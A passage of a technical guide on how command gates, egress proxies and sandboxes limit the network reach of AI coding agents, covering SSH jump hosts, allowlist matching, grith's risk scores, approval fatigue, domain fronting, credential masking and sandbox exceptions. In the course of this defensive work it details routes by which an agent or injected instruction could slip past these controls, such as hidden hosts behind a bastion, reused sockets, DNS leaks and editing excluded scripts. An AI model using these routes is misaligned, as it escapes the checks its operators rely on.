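| Source | `-J` inside the value of `-e` | The target `deploy@gpu01:/srv/app/` and the `HostName` setting |
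| Certainty | Configured | Configured |
| Machine that opens the connection | The agent's machine | bastion.example.com |
| Visible to a local firewall | Yes | No |

The second block in that configuration also sets bastion.example.com as the jump host, but ssh has already found a value on the command line.

The request to continue to gpu01 travels inside the encrypted connection to the bastion. If the agent replaced gpu01 with the name of a database server, a local firewall could not detect the change. According to Oracle, `ProxyJump` requires only SSH access to the jump host, with no special configuration on it. Allowing the bastion but only gpu01 behind it therefore requires either the check on the command text or a restriction on the bastion itself.

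Sometimes a command opens no new connection to the bastion for the firewall to detect. The `ControlMaster` setting lets later ssh commands reuse an open connection through a socket. If the developer has already logged in to gpu01 this way, the agent's rsync may send its files over the developer's connection. The socket's file name normally identifies the host, and *ssh_config(5)* recommends including the host, port and user. If a command names some other socket with `-S`, the data may go to a different host from the one in the command, so the checker should return "undecided".

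### Commands that run on the remote host

ssh can run a command on the machine it connects to, and that command can open further connections:

```
ssh web1 'curl -fsS https://docs.example.org/ > page.html'
```

The agent's machine connects to web1, and web1 connects to docs.example.org. The checker should list both destinations and record web1 as the machine that opens the second connection. A local proxy would detect only the first connection.

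To find such hosts, the checker has to parse the remote command as the remote shell will. ssh joins the words after the host with spaces and sends the result as one string. For `ssh web1 echo "ready; date"`, the local shell removes the quotation marks, so web1 receives `echo ready; date` and runs two commands. A checker that relied on the local quotation marks would find only `echo`. The remote user's shell may also not be Bash, and its parsing rules may differ.

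Much of what a remote command does depends on the remote machine. In `ssh web1 'curl "https://$HOST/"'`, the single quotes leave `$HOST` to be expanded by the shell on web1, so its value on the agent's machine doesn't matter. In `ssh web1 ./deploy.sh`, the script is on web1, where the checker normally can't read it. The result is undecided in both cases. But `ssh web1 bash -s < deploy.sh` sends a local script to a shell on web1, and the checker can parse that file before it is sent.

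An `ssh` command that includes no remote command, such as `ssh web1`, usually opens an interactive shell. If the agent keeps that session open, it can type further commands into it. These are input to a running program, so a gate that checks only new command strings for the local shell never receives them. The SSH configuration may also supply a remote command through `RemoteCommand`, so the checker has to look for that setting even when the command text includes no remote command.

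A remote command can itself run ssh. `ssh bastion.example.com ssh gpu01 uptime` contacts the same two machines as the version with `-J`, but the second ssh runs on the bastion, with the bastion's configuration and keys. Users sometimes add `-A`, which lets programs on the remote machine log in elsewhere with the user's own keys while the connection lasts. OpenBSD advises caution with this option because other people with enough access to the remote machine can also use the keys, and it suggests a jump host as a safer alternative. The checker should include `-A` in the record it shows to a person because the option extends what a remote command can reach. An administrator can limit this by restricting keys to particular destinations.

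If web1 has open internet access, a command run there over SSH can contact sites that the local allowlist excludes. Only a control on web1 or its network can block those connections. When the checker can't determine what a remote command will contact, the gate should treat permission to run it as permission to use web1's network access.

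## Matching destinations against the policy

Once the checker has returned its destination records, the command gate compares each one with the policy. A destination counts as forbidden if it matches a deny entry, permitted if it matches an allow entry and no deny entry, and unlisted if it matches neither. The gate then applies three rules in this order:

1. If any destination is forbidden, it refuses the command.
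2. If every destination is permitted, none is undecided and the list is complete, it allows the command.
3. Otherwise, it asks a person or runs the command with the network closed.

The checker refuses a command with one forbidden host and one undecided host, because no information a person could give about the undecided host would make the command acceptable. `ls` passes under rule 2 because its list of destinations is complete and empty. `curl "https://$HOST/health"` falls under rule 3 unless the checker can find the value of `HOST`.

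These rules cover only network access, so a tool may still block a command that passes them, for example because the command deletes files.

### The running example under two policies

The checker returns three destinations for the running example. Policy A has an allow entry for each of them, and policy B lacks the one for gpu01:

| Destination | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| bastion.example.com, port 22, SSH | Permitted | Permitted |
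| gpu01.int.example.com, port 22, SSH | Permitted | Unlisted |
| status.example.org, port 443, HTTPS | Permitted | Permitted |
| Result for the whole string | Allow | Ask, or run with the network closed |

The unknown build number makes no difference. Both SSH records are "configured", so the result holds only while the SSH configuration stays the same.

Under policy B, "closed" has to mean closed to every host. If the gate left the network open to permitted hosts, rsync could connect to the bastion, which would open the connection to gpu01. With the network fully closed, both rsync and curl fail, so the status page doesn't receive a false report. But a copy command is useless without a network, so the gate may as well ask. Closing the network makes more sense for a command like `make test`, which may contact undecided hosts but probably doesn't need any.

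The gate should decide on the whole string. If it removed rsync and ran the rest, curl would report a deployment that never happened.

A command may refer to an SSH host by an alias, such as `gpu01`, which the SSH configuration maps to the host's real name, such as `gpu01.int.example.com`. An allow entry should match only the real name, because anyone who can edit the configuration file can point the alias at another machine. A deny entry should match either name.

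### Wildcards, ports and addresses

An administrator could use one wildcard entry, `*.example.com`, to permit the bastion, gpu01 and every machine the company adds later. Tools differ in which names a wildcard matches. According to isorun's *Network filtering*, `*.openai.com` covers api.openai.com but not openai.com itself, which needs its own entry. If the wildcard stands for only one part of a name, as it does in web certificates, `*.example.com` doesn't cover gpu01.int.example.com. The gate also has to compare names part by part, because checking only whether a name ends in `example.com` would accept notexample.com.

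Deny and allow entries can overlap. isorun checks deny rules first, so a deny entry for `*.example.com` blocks docs.example.com even if that host has its own allow entry. An older version of grith's *9. Egress policy* describes a different order, in which a more specific pattern overrides a wildcard and a deny entry wins only over an allow entry for the same host or pattern. grith's order makes exceptions easier to write, but someone who adds a broad deny entry in an emergency can't be sure that it blocks every host it matches.

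**Ports** cause errors when an entry or a query leaves them out. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code permits every port on an allowed host listed without one, so an entry meant for a server's web pages also permits other services there. Docker's command for testing a policy instead assumes port 443 for a bare host or address, according to Docker's *sbx policy check network*. Testing `bastion.example.com` therefore shows whether the policy permits web traffic to the bastion, but the result for SSH may differ. The gate should always compare the host and port together, which for SSH in this example means `bastion.example.com:22`.

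**Bare IP addresses** don't match entries for names. If a command contains `https://203.0.113.7/`, the destination is unlisted unless the policy has an entry for that address or a range that includes it. The gate shouldn't permit the address just because an allowed name currently resolves to it, since hosting companies often serve many customers' sites from one address. Bare addresses also get past some network filters. For example, g0efilter, a filter for containers, has a mode that checks domains only when a program looks them up. This mode doesn't block hard-coded addresses, according to the documentation, but two other modes do.

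**Local addresses** lead to the agent's own machine or services close to it. On many cloud machines, the local address 169.254.169.254 is the metadata service, which can hand out credentials. A domain's owner can make its name resolve to a local address, and the result can change between the gate's check and the connection, so the proxy should check the resolved address. The gate can still apply the policy to local addresses that appear in the command. It should require policy entries for these addresses to include a port, because each local port may lead to a different service or, through SSH forwarding, to another machine.

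### Allow and deny lists resolve ambiguity in opposite directions

A policy entry for an IPv6 address can be ambiguous if it lacks the square brackets that separate the address from a port. The entry `::1:443` could mean port 443 on the address `::1`, which is the local machine, or every port on the address `::1:443`.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code blocks both meanings of such an entry when it is on a deny list. On an allow list, it uses only the meaning with a port if that parses cleanly, and otherwise may drop the entry.

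This makes sense because a deny entry that covers too little leaves open a connection the administrator meant to block, while an allow entry that covers too little only blocks some legitimate work until someone corrects it. If each possible meaning of an entry is a set of destinations, a deny entry should cover the union of those sets and an allow entry only their intersection. For `::1:443` the intersection is empty, so the strictest approach would drop the allow entry. Claude Code's slightly more lenient approach may permit a destination the administrator didn't have in mind, but only on one port of one address.

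A deny entry that Claude Code can't parse blocks nothing. The diagnostic command `claude doctor` warns about unreliable spellings, but only if an administrator runs it. A stricter gate would refuse to load a policy that contains an entry it can't parse.

The same rule applies to uncertainty about the command. If an earlier `if` statement sets `h` to either web1 or web2, the gate should allow `ssh $h uptime` only if the policy permits both hosts, and refuse it if the policy forbids either.

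### Fixed rules and risk scores

Some tools add up a risk score instead of applying fixed rules. grith runs 18 filters on each action and adds their results. According to grith's *Composite scoring*, it allows actions that score 3.0 or below, sends those that score above 3.0 and up to 8.0 to a person, and denies any that score higher.

Four of its published weights matter most for destinations:

- A GET request starts at 0.5, while a POST request or a shell command starts at 1.0, according to grith's *1. Operation risk scoring*.
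- The egress filter adds 3.5 for an unknown host and subtracts 1.0 for a trusted one.
- The reputation filter subtracts 1.0 for a host on its list of safe domains.
- grith's *4. Allowlist / denylist* gives the weights for the user's own entries, which subtract 1.0 for an allow entry and add 3.0 for a deny entry.

These weights give the following totals:

| Request | Calculation | Total | Decision |
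|---|---|---|---|
| GET to an unknown host | 0.5 + 3.5 | 4.0 | Ask |
| The same, with the user's allow entry | 0.5 + 3.5 − 1.0 | 3.0 | Allow |
| POST to that host, with the allow entry | 1.0 + 3.5 − 1.0 | 3.5 | Ask |
| GET to github.com | 0.5 − 1.0 − 1.0 | −1.5 | Allow |
| The same, with the user's deny entry | 0.5 − 1.0 − 1.0 + 3.0 | 1.5 | Allow |

In the last row, two built-in lists override the user's explicit deny entry, so that entry alone doesn't block the host. Under the fixed rules, the gate would refuse the request. An administrator can instead add the host to the egress filter's own list of blocked domains.

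A score can also offset the penalty for an unknown host without the user deciding anything. According to grith's *Filter config files*, the egress filter has 51 trusted domains, and the reputation filter has a separate list of 27 safe ones. A team's own file replaces the built-in list rather than extending it. If a team's egress file lists only its internal hosts, the egress filter treats every other host as unknown, but the reputation filter still subtracts 1.0 for any of its 27 domains. A GET request to one of them scores 0.5 + 3.5 − 1.0 = 3.0, and grith allows it.

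To prevent such offsets, the weight for an unknown host would have to keep the total above the threshold even after every possible deduction. A GET request adds 0.5, and the reputation filter and the user's allow entry each subtract 1.0, so the weight would have to be more than 4.5. The egress filter's older documentation gave it as 1.0. With today's other weights, a GET request to an unknown host would then total 1.5, well below the threshold.

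grith's *Meta-rules* describes a problem caused by offsetting scores. Two rules each subtracted 1.5 when a suspicious file name was the only evidence. Together with another reduction, they lowered the score for reading a file called `secrets.yaml` to 2.80, so an agent could read it without a prompt. grith's developers removed both rules.

Changing the threshold is risky for a similar reason. grith's *Tuning scoring thresholds* warns that raising it loosens everything at once. The page's sample configuration raises the threshold for allowing an action to 3.5, which is also the score the page gives for a connection to an unfamiliar IP address, so grith would allow that connection.

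The advantage of scores is that they can combine evidence about the destination with evidence about the data, while an allowlist gives the same answer whatever the agent has just read. In grith's *Exfiltration walkthrough*, a curl command that uploads a file of credentials to an unknown host scores 4.5, enough to trigger a prompt. For ten minutes after the agent reads a sensitive file, outbound connections score an extra 4.5, so the same upload totals 9.0 and is denied.

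A gate can have this advantage without the offsets if it applies the fixed rules first and uses the score only to make the result stricter. Recent access to credentials could then change "allow" to "ask", but a good reputation could not relax the result.

### Leaks through permitted hosts

Even a correct match shows only that the data goes to an approved host, and many approved hosts store content for anyone who signs up. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) lists common examples. Anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm or a repository on GitHub, and anyone can create a form on docs.google.com and read what others submit. An entry for `*.amazonaws.com` covers the company's own storage and every other Amazon customer's, including an attacker's.

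Ready-made allowlists contain many such hosts. The "Common dependencies" list that OpenAI offers for Codex in the cloud has about 70 domains, including github.com, google.com, azure.com and npmjs.org. The list is convenient for installing software, but it protects against leaks much less than an allowlist of the few hosts a project needs.

Trusted hosts may also get less scrutiny. According to grith's *18. Egress rate*, the filter leaves them out of its outbound traffic counts because routine connections would otherwise cause many prompts. It still includes them when checking for a burst of sending after many file reads, in case someone has put the wrong host on the trusted list.

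The simplest remedy is to permit more specific hosts. If the agent needs one storage bucket, the policy can list acme-reports.s3.eu-west-1.amazonaws.com instead of all of Amazon. For packages, the company can run an internal mirror that serves downloads and accepts no uploads from agents. But listing more specific hosts doesn't help when customers share the same host, as they do on github.com. The policy would then need rules for the rest of the address, such as "only repositories under github.com/acme/". A gate can apply such a rule to `git push` because the destination record keeps the whole address, but not to a script if it can't determine which address the script will contact.

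**Limits on request methods**, such as Codex's restriction to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, block publishing to npm and pushing to GitHub over HTTPS. They can also block legitimate downloads, since Git normally sends a POST request even to fetch a repository. Allowed requests can still carry data out in the URL, and PromptArmor points out that a GET request can submit answers to a Google form. These limits don't apply to SSH, which doesn't use HTTP methods.

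In grith, the HTTP method affects the score but rarely the decision. A POST request scores 0.5 more than a GET request, but this doesn't change the decision for an unknown host (4.5 instead of 4.0) or a fully trusted one (−1.0 instead of −1.5).

**Account-level controls** limit what the agent can do on a permitted host. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder for a credential, which the proxy replaces with the real one in outgoing requests. This lets the agent use the credential without holding a copy it could leak. Administrators should specify which hosts may receive each credential, because otherwise the proxy inserts it into requests to every host on the allowlist.

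A placeholder doesn't prevent the agent from using someone else's account. PromptArmor warns that an injected instruction can include the attacker's own key, which lets the agent upload data to the attacker's account on an approved service. The proxy can prevent this by replacing any credential the agent supplies with the company's own. Namespace, a cloud provider, documents egress rules that insert a stored credential into requests to a chosen domain, but the proxy must also remove the agent's credential. The company's account should have no permission to publish anything or share it with outsiders. This works well for GitHub and npm, which require an account for uploads, but not for forms that accept anonymous answers.

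### Prompts and approval fatigue

When a destination is unlisted or undecided, rule 3 leaves a choice between asking a person and closing the network. Asking is less safe than it seems because people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Anthropic measured the effect with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell as sessions went on. Auto mode's classifier caught 89%.

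The testers may have been less careful than developers protecting their own code, and Anthropic has an interest in a result that favours its classifier. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but wants more independent evidence of how well auto mode resists prompt injection. He doubts that any classifier would stop an ordinary-looking command that installs a malicious package. The classifier's results also vary with the test. According to Anthropic figures cited in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), on real traffic it missed 17% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 0.4% of the others.

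Even with these doubts, a gate shouldn't depend on a person to stop a leak. If people like these testers reviewed 100 dangerous commands, about 86 would run. A prompt that shows one unfamiliar host might work better than one that shows a whole command, but the study didn't test this.

The gate should therefore block network access when a command can probably do its work offline, and ask only when a person is likely to know the answer. For the running example under policy B, the prompt could show that the files would go to gpu01.int.example.com, which is not on the allowlist. For agents that run unattended, the gate can refuse unlisted hosts and log them, and an administrator can review the log and extend the allowlist. Claude Code has a strict setting that refuses such hosts without a prompt. The drawback is that someone has to add an entry whenever a project needs a new host.

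Careless approvals can also affect later decisions. grith's *Adaptive reputation* describes a table, built from people's past answers, that can let an action skip a prompt it would otherwise need. The action must have at least 8 observations and a trust score of 0.92. The score is the share of answers that were approvals, with each denial counted three times. If we ignore grith's gradual discounting of old answers, an action denied once needs 35 approvals to qualify, because 35 / (35 + 3) is just above 0.92. Some actions always need a prompt, including any with a detected secret. But the credential upload that scored 4.5 in grith's walkthrough contains only a file name, so the secret scanner finds nothing in it. If tired users approve similar uploads often enough, grith may start allowing them without a prompt.

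## Enforcing the decision on network connections

A command gate can allow `make test` without identifying the hosts the makefile contacts. The sandbox and its egress proxy then have to block any connection that the policy doesn't permit.

### Removing the direct route

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox uses a network namespace, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own network interfaces, routes and ports. The setup has four steps:

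1. Claude Code starts the proxy on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox.
2. A program called bubblewrap starts the command in a new namespace that has no connection to the machine's network.
3. A relay program, socat, links the namespace to the proxy. According to Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, which describes the package behind this sandbox, the link is a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine.
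4. Claude Code sets `HTTPS_PROXY` and similar environment variables, so that programs in the namespace send their requests to the proxy.

The variables only direct programs to the proxy. If a script unsets them, its connections fail because the namespace has no other route.

A command can also bypass the proxy by using a Unix socket to reach a program that has network access, such as Docker's background service or an SSH process that the developer has left connected for reuse. On Linux, Claude Code blocks these sockets only if the developer has installed an optional filter on system calls.

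macOS has no network namespaces. There, Claude Code starts the command under Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox framework, which by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The restriction also applies to any process the command starts.

On Linux, the command's network namespace has its own `localhost`, so the command can reach servers it started itself but not the developer's. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections to the developer's local servers by default. A setting for local testing opens every port on `localhost`.

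A developer can also build such a boundary from standard parts. In INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, the agent runs in a virtual machine, and the proxy program Squid runs outside it with an allowlist of 12 entries. Firewall rules in the virtual machine drop all outgoing traffic except traffic to the proxy, DNS servers and local Docker networks. The developer tested the rules by running curl without the proxy variables. A restart cleared the rules, so the developer added a service that reloads them and a warning in the shell prompt if loading fails.

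Ready-made sandboxes need the same kind of test. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a defect, since fixed, in the package that Claude Code's sandbox uses. The package did not properly enforce network limits when the policy listed no allowed domains, so a policy meant to block all connections could let some through.

Network limits also depend on limits on file access. Anthropic warns that without file isolation, an agent could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access. For example, a command could change a shell startup file that later runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to such files in the working directory, though commands can change most other files there.

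### What the proxy can read

When curl fetches an HTTPS address through a proxy, it first sends the proxy an unencrypted request that begins like this:

```
CONNECT status.example.org:443
```

The proxy checks the host and port against the policy. If the policy permits them, it opens a connection to the server and copies encrypted data in both directions. The proxy can log the host, the port, the time and the amount of data, but it can't read the rest of the web address, the request method or the content.

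Claude Code's proxy looks up a host name only after the name has passed the allowlist. Because a command in the Linux namespace can't query DNS itself, data hidden in the name of a refused host doesn't leave the machine. Data can leave this way under goose's macOS sandbox, which lets programs use the system's DNS service, and under INNOQ's firewall rules, which permit DNS queries to any server. INNOQ's developer plans to tighten those rules.

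The proxy also has to rely on the host name that the program supplies. Many sites share servers, so a program can give the proxy the name of a permitted site and put a different site's name in the encrypted request. Anthropic warns that this technique, called domain fronting, may let code in the sandbox reach hosts outside the allowlist.

Decrypting the traffic lets the proxy compare the two names. The proxy ends the encrypted connection itself, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the server. Every program in the sandbox then has to trust the proxy's certificate, which is why INNOQ's developer decided against decryption. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic to insert credentials, but this setting does not filter content.

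An administrator who wants content filtering can replace Claude Code's proxy with another one. Claude Code's allowlist, deny list and prompts then no longer apply to traffic through the new proxy, so the new proxy has to enforce the whole policy.

### Programs and protocols that the proxy does not carry

curl, npm and git over HTTPS read the proxy variables. Most database drivers, like plain ssh, ignore them and can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox. Some programs can use a proxy but need their own settings. INNOQ's developer had to add the proxy to the configuration of Gradle, a build tool.

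The error message helps distinguish an incompatible program from a forbidden host. According to Anthropic, when a program uses the proxy and the host isn't allowed, the program receives a 403 response or the user gets a prompt. A program that ignores the proxy fails with a system error, such as "Network is unreachable" on Linux, or with a failed name lookup. Adding the host to the allowlist doesn't fix those errors.

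The sandbox also blocks all traffic other than TCP, including `ping` and anything that uses UDP, such as HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP. Blocking HTTP/3 rarely matters because web clients can normally fall back to an older version over TCP.

### Hosts declared for each command

In September 2026, Anthropic added per-command host lists to Claude Code's auto mode. Suppose Claude is about to run `make docs`, and the makefile downloads a theme from themes.example.org and fonts from fonts.example.org, but neither host appears in the command text.

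1. Claude submits the command with a list that contains themes.example.org, which it found in the makefile.
2. The classifier reviews the command and the list together. It does so even if a permission rule would otherwise have approved the command.
3. If the classifier approves, the proxy opens themes.example.org to this command while it runs.
4. The makefile also tries fonts.example.org. The proxy refuses the connection without asking anyone, and the command's result names the host.
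5. Claude adds fonts.example.org and submits the command again, and the classifier reviews the new list.

The list adds to the sandbox's permanent allowlist, whose hosts every command can still reach. It can't override a deny entry, and Claude Code rejects such lists if an administrator has locked the allowlist.

When Claude declares the hosts a command needs, the system doesn't have to extract them from the command text. Claude can read the makefile to find them, and any host it misses stays blocked.

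Several kinds of error remain:

- **The list may contain too much.** It can include wildcards such as `*.pythonhosted.org`, which may open more hosts than the command needs.
- **An attacker may choose the host.** Injected text can tell Claude which host to list. A malicious package can also try to contact its own server, and the refusal then gives Claude that server's name as the apparent fix. Only the classifier, which misses some dangerous actions, stands between this suggestion and an open connection.
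- **The host may be right but the data wrong**, as in a mistaken push to a public project on github.com.
- **A retry repeats any work that the command did before the refusal**, such as publishing a page.

An extractor can catch some of the unnecessary hosts in a list. For `curl https://docs.example.org/`, a complete extraction contains one host, so a gate can refuse a list that also includes `uploads.example.net`. For `make docs`, the extraction is undecided and can't show that a listed host is unnecessary, so the gate has to rely on the classifier or a person.

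Under the two stricter presets described in Docker's *Local policy*, the proxy blocks a request that matches no rule and asks the developer to approve the destination. This keeps the agent's own list from influencing the decision, but it brings back the prompts that people stop reading.

### SSH through a proxy

An HTTP proxy can carry SSH, because it forwards whatever data the program sends after a `CONNECT` request. The difficulty is getting ssh to send that request.

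Claude Code does this only for git. It tunnels git's SSH connection through the proxy, which works on Linux once the host is allowed on port 22. On macOS, the connection fails even for an allowed host because the tunnel can't authenticate to the proxy. Anthropic suggests that macOS users switch the remote to HTTPS. Users who can't switch can run git's network commands outside the sandbox, where git can reach any host.

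goose also uses a tunnel. It includes a script that acts as an SSH `ProxyCommand` and passes SSH connections to goose's egress proxy, which applies these checks in order:

1. It can refuse connections back to the local machine, though this check is off by default.
2. It refuses bare IP addresses.
3. It refuses domains on a blocklist.
4. On ports 22, 2222 and 7999, which SSH servers commonly use, it permits only known git hosts such as GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket.

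goose is therefore stricter about SSH than about the web. An unfamiliar website is open unless it is on the blocklist, while an unfamiliar SSH server is closed. Limiting SSH to git hosts makes sense because these services accept git commands but normally don't let users log in to a shell or continue to other machines. The port numbers are a rough test, however, and don't cover SSH servers on other ports.

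In the running example, goose's proxy would refuse bastion.example.com. A user can add it to the list of git hosts, but a bastion gives far more access than GitHub.

A developer who builds a similar tunnel should put the `ProxyCommand` setting in an ssh configuration file that also applies to any jump host. If the setting were passed only through `-o` on the command line, the ssh process for the jump host would try to connect directly and fail.

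Docker's sandbox sends all outbound TCP through its proxy, including SSH. A rule such as `bastion.example.com:22` is enough to permit the connection.

| Traffic | Claude Code | goose | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl over HTTPS | Allowlist | Blocklist | Rules, with a preset for everything else |
| git over SSH | Allowlist on Linux, fails on macOS | Known git hosts | Rules, as for other TCP |
| Plain ssh | Can't connect | Known git hosts | Rules, as for other TCP |
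| UDP | Blocked | No direct connections | Blocked unless the user turns on an experimental feature |

None of these proxies can check the host behind a bastion.

### SSH keys that work only for certain hosts

When the proxy can't check an SSH host, restricting the key can still control whether the AI agent can log in to that host. SSH users often keep their keys in ssh-agent, a program unrelated to AI agents. It holds private keys in memory and signs login requests with them, so ssh doesn't need to read the key files. Miller's *SSH agent restriction* describes a feature of OpenSSH 8.9 that makes ssh-agent refuse to sign for any host that the user hasn't listed.

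For the running example, a developer could load a key like this:

```
ssh-add -h bastion.example.com -h deploy@gpu01.int.example.com ~/.ssh/deploy_key
```

The key then works for any user on the bastion but only for the user deploy on gpu01. ssh-agent enforces this in three steps:

1. `ssh-add` looks up each listed host in the developer's `known_hosts` files, which record the host keys that servers use to prove their identity. It gives these host keys to ssh-agent together with the private key.
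2. When ssh connects to a server, the server signs an identifier for that session with its host key. ssh passes the signature to ssh-agent, which verifies it.
3. ssh asks ssh-agent to sign the login request, which contains the session identifier and the user name. ssh-agent signs only if the host key and user match an entry.

Suppose the AI agent replaces gpu01 with a database server, db1. The local proxy again receives a connection to the bastion and permits it. The bastion connects to db1, but db1 has a different host key, so ssh-agent refuses to sign with the login key, and the login with that key fails.

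With `-J`, both logins start on the agent's machine, and the login to gpu01 merely passes through the bastion. Ordinary entries are therefore sufficient, and servers that lack the new feature still work. If the user instead forwards ssh-agent to the bastion with `-A` and runs a second ssh there, the entry for gpu01 has to specify the path:

```
bastion.example.com>deploy@gpu01.int.example.com
```

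gpu01 must then support the new login method as well. Miller considers paths less trustworthy than destinations. An attacker who controls the bastion can use the forwarded key for the hosts permitted through it, and can pass that use on to other machines. But the attacker can't forge the final destination.

The restriction applies only to logins with this key. A command can still log in with another key or a password, or forward a connection through the bastion to a service that doesn't use SSH, such as a database. An administrator can limit forwarding with the `PermitOpen` setting on the bastion's SSH server.

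The developer's private key file and `known_hosts` also need protection from the AI agent. If the agent can read the private key file, it can use the key without ssh-agent. If it can change `known_hosts` before the developer runs `ssh-add`, it can make a listed name refer to another server's key. goose's sandbox blocks writes to the `~/.ssh` directory, but its documentation lists no block on reads.

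In Claude Code, this feature conflicts with the sandbox. Programs reach ssh-agent through a Unix socket, which the sandbox can block, and for git over SSH on Linux, Anthropic advises leaving the key readable as a file. Opening all Unix sockets would restore access to ssh-agent but also expose other local services.

### Rules tied to a program and a host

An open host is normally available to every program in the command. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, can restrict it to particular programs. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the proxy checks both the destination and the program that opened the connection, and permits the connection only if both match the same block of the policy. This block would permit the status report in the running example:

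```
network_policies:
  report_status:
    name: report-status
    endpoints:
      - host: status.example.org
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/done"
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
```

A Python script in the same sandbox can't contact status.example.org, because the block lists only curl. With `protocol: rest`, the proxy also decrypts the traffic and checks each request, so curl can fetch `/done` but can't upload a file or fetch another page.

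Rules for URL paths are useful when many customers share a host. One of NVIDIA's examples lets an agent read everything that its GitHub token can read, change one repository, and create or edit only issues in another. The proxy can apply these rules to a script's requests even if a check of the command text doesn't find their addresses.

For SSH, an administrator would leave out `protocol` and list `/usr/bin/ssh` with bastion.example.com and port 22. The proxy then checks the program, host and port but passes the data through without reading it. Policy changes don't interrupt raw connections that are already open, so removing the bastion from the policy leaves existing SSH sessions running.

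A rule that lets a program connect to a host can't take into account why the program is running. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI agent to only git* gives a policy that lets git and GitHub's command-line tool reach GitHub, and lets the Python package installers pip and uv reach the Python package index. The policy has no rules for paths, so git could still push private code to someone else's repository. Allowing an interpreter such as Python is riskier because the rule would cover any script the agent writes.

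### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

With credential masking, commands receive a placeholder instead of the real credential, which the proxy inserts into permitted requests. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument for such designs, which is that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model.

The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to find the placeholder. If decryption is off, the server receives the placeholder and rejects the login, so the command fails but exposes nothing.

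Amazon's cloud service requires more work because its clients use the secret key to sign requests and never send the key itself. A signature made with a placeholder is invalid, so Claude Code's proxy signs the request again with the real key. The proxy can recognise these requests only if the key's public identifier is also replaced with a placeholder. If a developer masks only the secret, Amazon rejects the requests.

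The proxy can't recompute the signatures on streaming uploads or presigned URLs (web addresses that include a signature), so both fail when a command creates them with masked keys.

On Linux, a developer can mask a token in a configuration file by writing a pattern that matches it. Commands then read a copy of the file with a placeholder instead of the token. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the real file readable, which can expose the token. Anthropic recommends a stricter setting for files in which the pattern might miss a secret. On macOS, the sandbox normally blocks the whole file, so tools that use it to log in stop working.

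A masked credential still has all its permissions, so the developer should also limit what it can do. SSH uses encryption that this proxy can't decrypt, so masking can't protect SSH keys. For those, ssh-agent does a similar job by supplying signatures without revealing the key.

### Settings that let commands run outside the sandbox

Some tools can't work in a sandbox, so sandboxes provide exceptions. In Claude Code, `excludedCommands` lists commands that run with the user's full access, without the network proxy. Claude Code matches these entries against the command's text, with several restrictions:

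- Every command in the string has to match. With an entry for `docker compose *`, the string `npm ci && docker compose build` stays in the sandbox.
- A string that contains `cd`, a nested command or a redirection to a file stays in the sandbox.
- A script that runs docker internally doesn't match an entry for docker.

These rules limit which text qualifies but not what the program does. If an entry names a script in the project directory, the agent can edit the script and then run it with full access. Similarly, if an entry allows `docker compose *`, the agent can edit the file that defines what docker compose runs.

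Other exceptions can apply to any command. By default, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing. Claude can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and some saved approvals allow this without a prompt. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the proxy allows connections to hosts outside the allowlist unless a strict setting is on.

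A cloned repository can include settings that loosen the sandbox. Claude Code ignores them if an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory. The administrator should also stop Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox and make it exit if the sandbox can't start.

Even these settings don't cover plugins that Claude writes for itself, which Anthropic calls mods. Processes that a mod starts run outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's changelog, since November 2026 mods have turned on without asking in auto mode, even if an administrator has disabled unsandboxed commands or locked the allowed domains. An administrator who needs a firm boundary can run the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine with its own network limits.

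### What each check catches

The table assumes a text check that follows the rules in the earlier sections and a sandbox with a working proxy.

| Case | Check on the command text | Check on the connection |
|---|---|---|
| A host written in the command | Catches it before anything runs | Catches it when the program connects |
| A host in a makefile or script | Only if the checker can read and parse the file | Catches it |
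| A host chosen by a redirect | Detects only that the program follows redirects | Catches it |
| A program that an installed package starts | Can only mark the install as undecided | Catches its connections |
| Data hidden in a name lookup | Only if the name is in the text | Blocks it if the sandbox has no DNS access |
| A different site inside encrypted traffic | Only if the command sets it openly | Only if the proxy decrypts and compares the names |
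| The wrong repository on a permitted host | If the address is in the text or git's configuration | Only if the proxy decrypts and has rules for paths |
| A machine behind a jump host | If the checker can resolve the SSH configuration | Misses it, but a restricted key can block the login |
| A connection that a remote command opens | Only if the remote command's text names the host | Misses it |
| An SSH connection that is already open | Can mark it as undecided | Only if the sandbox blocks Unix sockets |
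| A command that runs outside the sandbox | Still applies | Does not apply |

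## Testing destination extraction and command gates

A check on command text works only if it parses each command correctly, and existing checkers often fail to do so. Li counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 that describe ways to bypass approval of shell commands. Of these, 58 concern ten widely used coding agents, and 113 concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The counts partly reflect how closely researchers examined each product, so they do not reliably show which is safest.

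Li's *ParseGap* and the *CARE* paper by Liu and colleagues measure how well command checkers stop harmful commands. Neither measures whether a checker finds the right hosts, which requires a different kind of test.

### How ParseGap compares a checker with Bash

ParseGap, the test program that gave Li's preprint its name, handles each command in four steps:

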